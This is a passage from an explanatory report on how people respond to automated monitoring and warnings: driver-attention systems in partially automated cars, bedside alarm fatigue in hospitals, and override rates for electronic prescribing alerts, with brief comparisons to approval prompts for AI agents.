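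Nobody in the study used Autopilot with the reminders switched off, either. If distraction grows anyway as people get comfortable with automation, the drivers might have become even less attentive without reminders. A parallel study of Volvo's Pilot Assist gives this some support. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo for four weeks, in three groups with different versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than without it. Two groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, the only one to drive with updated reminders, did not become more distracted, but its members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. The researchers did not attribute the difference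 between the groups to the software, because they had also started recruiting people who drove a lot on highways.

The opposing view is that drivers found an easier way to satisfy the sensor than watching the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". On this view, the reminders changed behavior very effectively, but they taught drivers to nudge the wheel rather than watch the road.

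Both accounts fit the data, and the choice between them depends largely on whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. Multiplying the rate of reminders by their average length gives about 16 minutes of active reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and about 17 in the fourth. Drivers spent about as much time being warned in both weeks, but by the fourth the warnings were mostly shorter and more frequent. This is probably an improvement, since a driver who looks up after three seconds can avoid some crashes that a driver who looks up after 20 can't. However, IIHS notes that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little.

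The study provides no good evidence that drivers paid more attention overall. It measured behavior only during each reminder and in the ten seconds before and after it, not over whole trips, and it didn't measure crash risk. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and it's unclear whether their behavior had settled by the fourth week. The safest conclusion is that reminders backed by a lockout shortened lapses.

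### Gaze cameras

Drivers should find it harder to fool a camera with a nudge of the steering wheel. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), by the American motoring organization AAA, compared two cars that monitored the driver with a camera and two that monitored only steering. Test drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down, and AAA timed how long each car took to warn them. Gizmodo lists daytime averages of about 6 seconds for a Subaru Forester and 8 for a Cadillac Escalade, which had cameras, against 38 for a Tesla Model 3 and 75 for a Hyundai Santa Fe. The results at night were similar, probably because, as Autoblog (2022) notes, the cameras used infrared light.

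AAA's test drivers also tried to evade the monitoring as much as possible. According to *Face It*, AAA's summary of the results, they managed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction with steering-wheel monitoring, while the cameras allowed 2.25 minutes of distraction in a ten-minute drive. Neither type of system switched itself off, even after several warnings. The drivers were acting on instructions, so the results are good evidence about the equipment but don't show how ordinary drivers would adapt to a camera over a month.

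Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways and uses a camera to check where they are looking. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

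The camera system defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers about 170 meters in that time. But even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver, who was probably busy with the navigation screen, repeatedly looked away with only short glances back. If half a second is enough to reset the timer, a driver can look away for four and a half seconds out of every five and never receive an alert. The German train drivers followed a similar pattern when they released their pedals every 10 to 20 seconds.

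In the Philadelphia crash, the camera could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, and she was probably using her phone. She had also been drinking and was driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, so better gaze monitoring might not have prevented the crash. Ford had designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

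The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. That would make the test harder to pass without watching the road. It would probably also produce more false alarms, since careful drivers also look away often, to check their mirrors and look over their shoulders.

*Tesla rated 'poor' in automated driving safety test* (Krisher, 2024) reports that IIHS gave only one of 14 partially automated systems an "acceptable" rating for its safeguards. IIHS found that most of the systems did not check adequately that drivers were paying attention, or did not warn them strongly enough when they weren't.

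### A paid operator in Tempe

The drivers in these studies were using automation for convenience, but Uber employed an operator to watch its experimental self-driving car from the driver's seat and take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the employee had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

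The automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late to respond as designed. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had been looking away from the road for an extended period, toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

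Streetsblog USA reports that five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard against her relying too much on the automation. A second person can fail in the same way as the first, as happened in the Hoxie train collision, but both crew members there were exhausted. A colleague in the next seat is less likely to be distracted by the same phone, and most people would hesitate to look at their own phone for long with a colleague watching.

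Uber's cars also had cameras that recorded whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that the company rarely used them to check on operators. Investigators used the footage to help explain the death only after it had happened. They also found that the test program had no formal safety plan, no dedicated safety staff and no proper operating procedures. An alert inside the car would have been useful, but a supervisor who regularly reviewed a few minutes of video might have noticed a habit of looking away long before the crash.

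Earlier incidents had suggested that the operators were needed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, but in one case an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. The Arizona authorities had not collected safety information from companies testing such cars. According to AZPM, the NTSB later urged states to require a plan for managing inattentive operators before allowing tests on public roads, and Uber went back to two operators per car.

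The operator was at fault, but so was Uber. It had removed her colleague, left her alone to watch for a rare failure, and seldom checked whether she was watching. A company that hires people to supervise AI agents could easily repeat that arrangement.

### Imitation hands and the Autopilot recall

Companies have sold weights that attach to a steering wheel and imitate the pull of a hand, so that a torque sensor stops prompting the driver. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered the maker of one such product to stop selling it, saying it was meant to get around a safety feature. The order did not fix the sensor, which can also be fooled without equipment. In the IIHS study, drivers ended about 3 percent of reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Reveals Camera-Based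 Driver Monitoring Systems Perform Best but Not Foolproof* (2022) reports AAA's finding that a driver determined to cheat could defeat cameras too.

Meanwhile, NHTSA opened an investigation into the design of Autopilot itself in August 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. Some drivers had found it easy to fool the system Tesla used to check that their hands were on the wheel (AgriNews, 2023). NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

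Tesla sent out the remedy as a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage. The update included more prominent controls and further alerts. It also included, in wording quoted by Teslarati, "eventual suspension" from automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility. This extended lockouts beyond a single trip by basing them on a driver's record.

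Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars and the agency's own preliminary tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which makes that part a poor safeguard against their own misuse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes a finding that when testers covered the camera inside the car, they could find no difference between cars with and without the update in when the warnings began. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than this test, because even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash and the agency gave no rate with which to compare them.

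Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or almost 99 percent, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That would be an excellent result for an ordinary recall, but the figure measures only installations, and drivers of cars with the new software can still fail to watch the road.

More recent concerns are mostly about Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which can also obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires an attentive driver. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocked the cabin camera or when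 the driver wore sunglasses or a hat. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) had already described a sleeping driver in sunglasses on a Canadian mountain pass in July. By November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) had reported dozens of dangerous instances in the United States and Canada.

NHTSA is also running two investigations of Full Self-Driving, but they mainly concern the car's own driving. It opened one in October 2025 over traffic violations and crashes. In March 2026 it escalated the other, which is about whether the system recognizes poor visibility and warns the driver. European authorities have already approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked them to keep sealed, according to Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed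 asleep*.

The videos are good evidence that a person can sleep in these cars for at least a while without the car stopping. They can't establish how often this happens, because nobody films the drivers woken by an alarm, and a more capable system may also tempt more people to doze. Crash reports don't show how often it happens either. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal American crashes in federal filings but questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. The NTSB concluded from the BlueCruise investigations that NHTSA's data on such crashes are probably incomplete. To find out whether monitoring works, regulators would need records of ordinary trips as well as crashes, including where drivers were looking when no alarm sounded.

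## Hospital monitor alarms

Unlike car regulators, hospitals have a record of ordinary use. Bedside monitors can log every alarm, including the many unnecessary ones, so researchers can compare how often staff hear an alarm with how often it matters. A nurse's job also differs from a driver's, because a nurse looking after several patients can't watch all their screens and relies on the monitors to sound an alarm when a reading looks wrong. The nurse then has to work out whether something really is wrong. In that respect an alarm resembles an approval prompt, except that the patient's condition can keep getting worse until the nurse responds.

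### Thresholds, delays and priority levels

A monitor continuously measures vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, which is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement crosses its threshold, such as a heart rate of 130 beats per minute. The monitor may wait until the reading has stayed beyond the threshold for several seconds before sounding the alarm. The alarm's priority level determines how urgent it sounds. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* gives the example of a newborn whose oxygen saturation stays at 84 percent for more than 10 seconds, which sets off a yellow alarm, the less urgent of that unit's two levels.

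Other software checks the electrical signal from electrodes on the patient's skin for abnormal heart rhythms, or arrhythmias. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes monitors with four priority levels. A "crisis" alarm repeats three beeps continually, a "warning" is two beeps, an "advisory" is one, and a "message" is silent text on the screen. The most serious arrhythmia alarms keep sounding until a clinician silences them, even if something harmless set them off, such as the patient brushing their teeth.

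An alarm set off by toothbrushing is false, because the monitor has misread the patient's condition. But an alarm can also be true and need no action. For example, a patient's heart may produce a short run of abnormal beats and then recover by itself. A better detector would prevent the false alarm but not the true one, which will keep sounding until the hospital decides that such events don't need an alarm. Clinicians call an alarm actionable if it requires someone to act.

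### One month in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, because the hospital had already tried to restrict sound to alarms it considered clinically important. That still left 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

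Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of arrhythmia, using the full electrical recording and, where necessary, the patient's blood pressure and medical notes. They judged 88.8 percent of the alarms to be false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave an unusually weak signal in most of the electrode readings, accounted for 45 percent of the alarms they reviewed. This makes the overall figure a poor guide to a typical patient. But even if every alarm from that one patient was false, nearly 80 percent of the alarms from the other patients were false too.

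Some kinds of alarm were much more reliable than others. Of the 158 alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, 107 were true. About 95 percent of the 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm were false, and the true ones needed no treatment. It would therefore be sensible for a nurse to run to every ventricular fibrillation alarm and respond more slowly to the others.

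But nurses can't ignore the less reliable kinds of alarm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can become fatal. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients. Five of them died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders.

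Many of the alarms were avoidable. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the default threshold of 130. Nobody raised the threshold, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The software also raised false alarms for asystole, meaning that the heart has stopped. In 91 percent of these, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven available electrode readings. Reducing false alarms often means missing more emergencies, but here designers could probably have avoided that trade-off by using data the monitor was already collecting.

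### Why nurses take longer to respond

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) examined how alarms affect the people who hear them by filming 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital. Up to six cameras in each room recorded 210 hours of care for 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers watched the recordings and classified an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or if it should have led to either but staff missed or misread it. Excluding technical alarms, 12.9 percent of alarms in intensive care and 1 percent on the ward were actionable.

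The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. This left 647 alarms, for which the response times in minutes were:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | 0–29 | 30–79 | 80 or more |
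|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, estimate from statistical model | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Intensive care, observed median | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Ward, estimate from statistical model | 7.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Ward, observed median | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75 percent | 17.8 | 22.4 | 57.6 |

In the model, response times rise steadily in both places, but the observed times on the ward follow this pattern less consistently. The median response was a little faster after 80 or more useless alarms than after fewer than 30. The slowest responses were slower, however, with a quarter of the alarms in the highest category going unanswered for almost an hour. That category contained only 85 alarms in total, and its modeled times were not significantly different from those in the middle category.

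Habituation is the obvious explanation, but not the only possible one. A child whose monitor sounds constantly may also be sicker or have a busier nurse, and the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for either. Slow responses could also cause many of the useless alarms. If a sensor comes loose while the nurse is busy elsewhere, it may keep setting off alarms until somebody fixes it. Each of those alarms gets its own long response time, so a single long absence could account for many of the slowest responses on the ward.

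Alternatively, the nurses may have been making sensible choices about which alarms could wait. Some evidence for this comes from a larger study that Bonafide's group published in 2017, with 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But nurses responded to the actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* They also responded faster when no family member was with the child, which makes sense if they expected a parent to call for help.

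This result is encouraging but may be partly circular. If the 2017 study defined actionable alarms as the earlier one did, a fast response could make an alarm more likely to count as actionable. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find a child who needs oxygen, though after ten minutes the child may have recovered. Reviewers were supposed to catch cases where someone should have intervened, but those are harder to judge from a recording. Fifty alarms is also a small sample from which to conclude that nurses can reliably tell which ones matter.

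Workload and tiredness also played a part. Nurses with only one patient responded in 3.5 minutes on average, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, and responses became a little slower with each hour of the shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. This could be because nurses habituate to alarms over a career, or because experienced nurses have learned which alarms they can safely leave.

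Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar pattern in three Swedish emergency departments, where monitors raised 396,011 alarms in two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a one-second longer delay in confirming severe alarms, while about five extra alarms an hour was associated with the same increase for less severe ones. If staff had simply become numb to the noise, the delay for severe alarms would probably have grown more than this. However, pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has assessed the patient. Staff also had to confirm severe alarms by hand at the bedside, while less severe ones could stop by themselves, so there was less pressure to deal with those quickly.

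In interviews, the Swedish staff described some habituation to the alarms. One nurse compared them to the boy who cried wolf. A doctor said beeping could go on for a long time when the nurse was away, because everyone else assumed it was somebody else's problem. A quieter monitor wouldn't necessarily fix this lack of clear responsibility.

Triage probably explains much of the delay, and workload explains a good part of the rest. But Drew and colleagues recount a death in 2010 that is hard to attribute to triage. A patient's monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Triage can also gradually become habituation, since a nurse who has sensibly ignored a child's last 80 alarms may no longer be judging the next one at all. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*,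 note that researchers still have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, which makes the two even harder to separate.

Nurses also need information to triage alarms sensibly. In the 2015 study, the text message to a nurse's phone gave the room number and the word "monitor", but nothing about the patient or the kind of alarm. A nurse in another room had to rely on what she already knew about the child. An approval prompt that shows only the name of a tool leaves the user in much the same position.

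### Reported deaths and what accreditors require

In April 2013 the Joint Commission (2013), a private body that accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm fatigue. The commission's database contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. According to ECRI (2013), a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, 80 of these ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay.

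These figures show that patients die in events involving alarms, but not how often, or how many die because of alarm fatigue. Reporting to the database is voluntary, and according to the alert, hospitals underreport such events. There is also no count of the patients whom alarms saved. The reported causes included missing or inadequate alarm systems, alarms that staff couldn't hear in part of the unit, and alarms that somebody had wrongly switched off. Staff can't become used to an alarm they never hear, so reducing alarm fatigue would do little for some of these patients. Fatigue could have contributed to the switched-off alarms, because somebody may have silenced them after hearing too many useless ones.

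Counts from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, are no more reliable. The Joint Commission found more than 560 alarm-related deaths in an FDA database, while ECRI cites 216 manufacturer reports of such deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. The two may have counted different kinds of report, but the size of the gap suggests that neither number is a good estimate of the real toll. The alert's best-known statistic is that 85 to 99 percent of alarms don't require clinical intervention, as reported in *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety* (Becker's ASC Review). The studies by Drew and Bonafide are broadly consistent with that, though the share varies a lot between units.

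The Joint Commission introduced its alarm requirements in stages. From January 2014, hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, and a second phase, from January 2016, covered how they managed them (Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*). The current rules are in its *National Performance Goals* (2025), which replaced the older safety goals in January 2026 but, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), introduced no new requirements.

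Under the current rules, an accredited hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds, its own history of incidents, and whether each alarm is needed or merely adds to the noise. Its written policies for managing those alarms must cover suitable settings, when staff may disable an alarm, who may change its limits or turn it off, and how staff monitor and respond to it.

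Making someone responsible for the settings is useful, because many of the San Francisco alarms came from defaults that nobody had adjusted. But the rules set no target for response times and no maximum number of alarms, though some industrial plants have such a maximum. A hospital could have excellent written policies and still have 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The lack of a maximum may be deliberate, since a single limit would be hard to apply to both an intensive care unit and a general ward.

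### Boston Medical Center

The best-known attempt to reduce alarms began in 2011 at Boston Medical Center. Monitors on 28 patients in the pilot cardiology unit were producing 87,870 audible alarms a week, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014). That is nearly 450 per patient per day, more than twice the rate in the San Francisco intensive care units.

A team from several disciplines tried to make every audible alarm actionable. They removed the sound from alarms they considered clinically insignificant, changed default limits, and required staff to respond to every significant alarm. ECRI adds that nurses no longer had to wait for a doctor's order to adjust a patient's limits if a second nurse agreed. At the Philadelphia children's hospital, by contrast, nurses needed an order, so they had less opportunity to stop a nuisance alarm quickly.

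Audible alarms in the pilot unit fell by 89 percent, to roughly 50 per patient per day, and measured noise fell from 90 to 72 decibels. Before the change, none of the nursing staff who answered a survey found the noise acceptable. Afterwards 64 percent did, and nurses reported less fatigue at the end of their shifts. The hospital then extended the new defaults to all 310 of its beds with heart monitors outside intensive care, where alarms fell by 60 percent. Later the team noticed that a fast heartbeat could set off two different crisis alarms. Downgrading one of them cut crisis alarms by another 41 percent, and the monitors still recorded the downgraded alarm for clinicians to review.

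Clinicians can disagree about which alarms are significant. Whalen and colleagues, who described the Boston project in 2014, gave accelerated ventricular rhythm the highest priority so that nurses would see it when it happened. Drew and colleagues objected that patients tolerate this rhythm well and guidelines recommend no treatment. Their own hospital made the alarm silent and expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. The Boston approach has the advantage of consistency, since an alarm either requires a response or makes no sound, but it works only if the team puts each alarm in the right group.

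The evidence on safety is much weaker than the evidence on noise. Boston Medical Center told ECRI that since the pilot it had had no incident reports or "code blues", emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing has stopped, in any of these units. This probably refers only to events connected with alarms, because across 310 beds over several years some patients will have a cardiac arrest however good their monitoring is. Incident reports are also a poor way to detect missed emergencies, since somebody has to notice that an alarm would have helped. The project had no comparison group, and the published accounts give no response times before and after the change.

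### Longer delays and wider limits

Hospitals can remove many alarms with small changes to settings. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes a 2022 analysis by McGrath and colleagues of more than 150,000 hours of monitoring on general wards. Lowering the oxygen threshold from 88 to 80 percent would have removed 88 percent of the oxygen alarms, and delaying each alarm by 15 seconds would have removed 71 percent of the rest. Together, the changes would have left about 3.5 percent of the original oxygen alarms.

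The two changes carry different risks. A 15-second delay is short compared with the roughly ten minutes the Philadelphia nurses typically took to respond, so it would be offset if it made them even slightly quicker. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent means the alarm doesn't sound until a patient is seriously short of oxygen, which could delay it by far more than 15 seconds if the decline is gradual. The lower threshold may be reasonable on a general ward where the alternative is no continuous monitoring, but it would be a strange choice for a patient in intensive care.

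Even an alarm delay has to suit the condition being monitored. In San Francisco, a 10-second delay would have silenced 85 percent of true ventricular tachycardia alarms. A 30-second delay would have silenced slightly more, but Drew and colleagues rejected it as too extreme because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest.

Calculations like these also assume that brief alarms are unimportant. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, from a Kenyan newborn unit, found that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay would have made the unit much quieter. But some alarms may be brief because a nurse heard them and helped the baby, and delaying those alarms would also delay the help. The American newborn unit with the red and yellow alarms recognized this problem. Its records showed when an alarm had ended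 without anyone silencing it, but not whether somebody had moved the baby or increased the oxygen.

Limits tailored to each patient avoid some of these compromises. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, includes an American study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15 percent. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43 percent without apparent harm to patients. Nurses often don't get round to such adjustments, so Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should prompt them. If a patient's heart rate averages 135, for example, the monitor could display an option to raise the limit, and later an option to restore it. This would have spared one patient's nurses thousands of alarms, but busy staff might accept the prompts without thinking. If a patient was slowly getting worse, the monitor could display a series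 of prompts to widen the limits, each of which would look reasonable.

### Whether fewer alarms help patients

Fewer alarms clearly make hospitals quieter, which is worthwhile in itself because patients need sleep. It is much less clear that staff respond faster to the remaining alarms. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier review of seven studies that described shorter response times with more intelligent alarm systems, but they treat this as secondary evidence. They conclude that the effects of alarm management on safety remain uncertain, and they found no consistent evidence that quieter units led to measurable benefits for patient safety.

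Training staff seems to help only modestly. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of effective responses rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent after nurses received a manual on managing alarms. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or responded late to more than half of the alarms.

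The most favorable evidence on patients comes from Dartmouth, where the hospital used the 80 percent oxygen threshold and 15-second delay. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* (Welch, 2011) reports a dramatic fall in emergency calls to the hospital's rapid response team and in transfers to intensive care. Welch worked for Masimo, which makes monitors. It also isn't clear how much of the fall came from the quieter settings and how much from continuous monitoring itself. The result at least suggests that monitoring can be useful with very few alarms. In the 2022 analysis, settings of this kind produced 4.2 alarms per patient per day, compared with 83 under typical intensive care settings.

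*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a recent randomized trial, measured harm directly, but it studied a different kind of alarm, which sounds when a patient at risk of falling tries to get up. On wards that used these alarms heavily, cutting back was "non-inferior" to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls was unlikely to exceed a margin chosen in advance. The trial couldn't establish whether removing the alarms completely was safe. It supports reducing alarms that have never been shown to work, but it provides little evidence about heart monitors, which detect some emergencies that nobody would otherwise notice in time.

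A similar trial of heart monitors would have to be very large, because the events that matter are rare. The San Francisco units had only 12 sustained episodes of ventricular tachycardia in a month, among more than 380,000 audible alarms. Hospitals can get some of the information sooner by staging emergencies. PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023) describes how researchers simulated dangerously low oxygen levels on children's wards to study what made the response succeed. Helpful factors included a second notification, teamwork among staff, and a direct view of the patient, all of which a hospital could add without changing its alarm thresholds.

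## Safety alerts in electronic prescribing

Prescribing alerts resemble an agent's approval prompts more closely than bedside alarms do. They interrupt a busy doctor mid-task, and the doctor has to change the order or override the warning before continuing. Overriding a drug alert corresponds to approving an agent's action, because both let the risky step go ahead. But the doctor chose the drug and usually knows the patient, while an agent's user has to judge an action that software proposed. Doctors therefore often have good reasons for overriding, which makes their override rates hard to interpret.

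### How an alert fires

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and a database of rules. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that an interaction alert typically appears when someone selects a drug that could interact with another the patient takes. The alert describes the possible harm and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs. An allergy alert appears when the record lists an allergy to the drug.

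A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing the message, and some systems also prompt for a reason. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of 17 publications, describes how this can go wrong. The doctor may not read the alert, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but click the wrong option. Any of these can lead to an override, but so can a careful decision that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Following an alert can also be a mistake if the patient needed the drug.

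The alerts are often wrong, for example because the patient's list of medicines is out of date or their allergy record is inaccurate. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5 and 39 percent of alerts were false positives.

### Override rates since 2006

The 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of most kinds of alert, but only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings. In one hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 percent over five years.

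More recent override rates are no lower. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90 percent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98 percent of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

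Alerts can still be useful at these rates, since an alert that doctors override nine times in ten changes one order in ten. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported some improvement in prescribing. The benefit to patients is less clear. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction checking on patients as unproven.

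### Justified and careless overrides

Researchers usually judge an override by reading the patient's record and deciding whether the drug was reasonable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used this method in American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. It examined eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 68 percent were appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The results may not apply to prescribers who override less often. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, so a high override rate alone is very weak evidence of carelessness.

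Harm to patients is a poor guide too. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed between 2.3 and 6 percent of overrides. Of the two studies that also assessed whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8 percent of overrides and the other found none. A doctor can override alerts carelessly for years without hurting anyone, and a patient may react badly to a drug that was still the best choice.

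Doctors often enter no useful reason for overriding an alert. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), 53 percent of prescribers in one study gave no clinical justification for overriding critical alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" revealed little about alert fatigue. However, a hospital can check whether the monitoring took place. In her thesis, van der Sijs examined whether doctors who had overridden a warning about a dangerous heart rhythm then arranged an electrocardiogram, which would detect it.

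Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that similar override rates for all kinds of alert would point more strongly to fatigue, because people who read the alerts should treat serious ones differently. By this test, the doctors at one hospital in the 2006 review were reading at least some of them. They overrode 27 percent of serious overdose alerts, 53 percent of less serious overdose alerts, and 85 percent of serious interaction alerts.

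Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is better than the override rate because it separates people who have stopped paying attention from people who had good reasons to override alerts all along. But it takes much more work, since somebody has to judge individual decisions. Only three of the 22 reviews they examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

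### Workload, repetition and the passage of time

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. One is that clinicians are overloaded, with too much to deal with and too many uninformative alerts. The other is that they become desensitized to a particular alert, which is much the same as habituation. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

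Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues. But each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. These estimates don't apply to drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of those, which left little room for the rate to fall.

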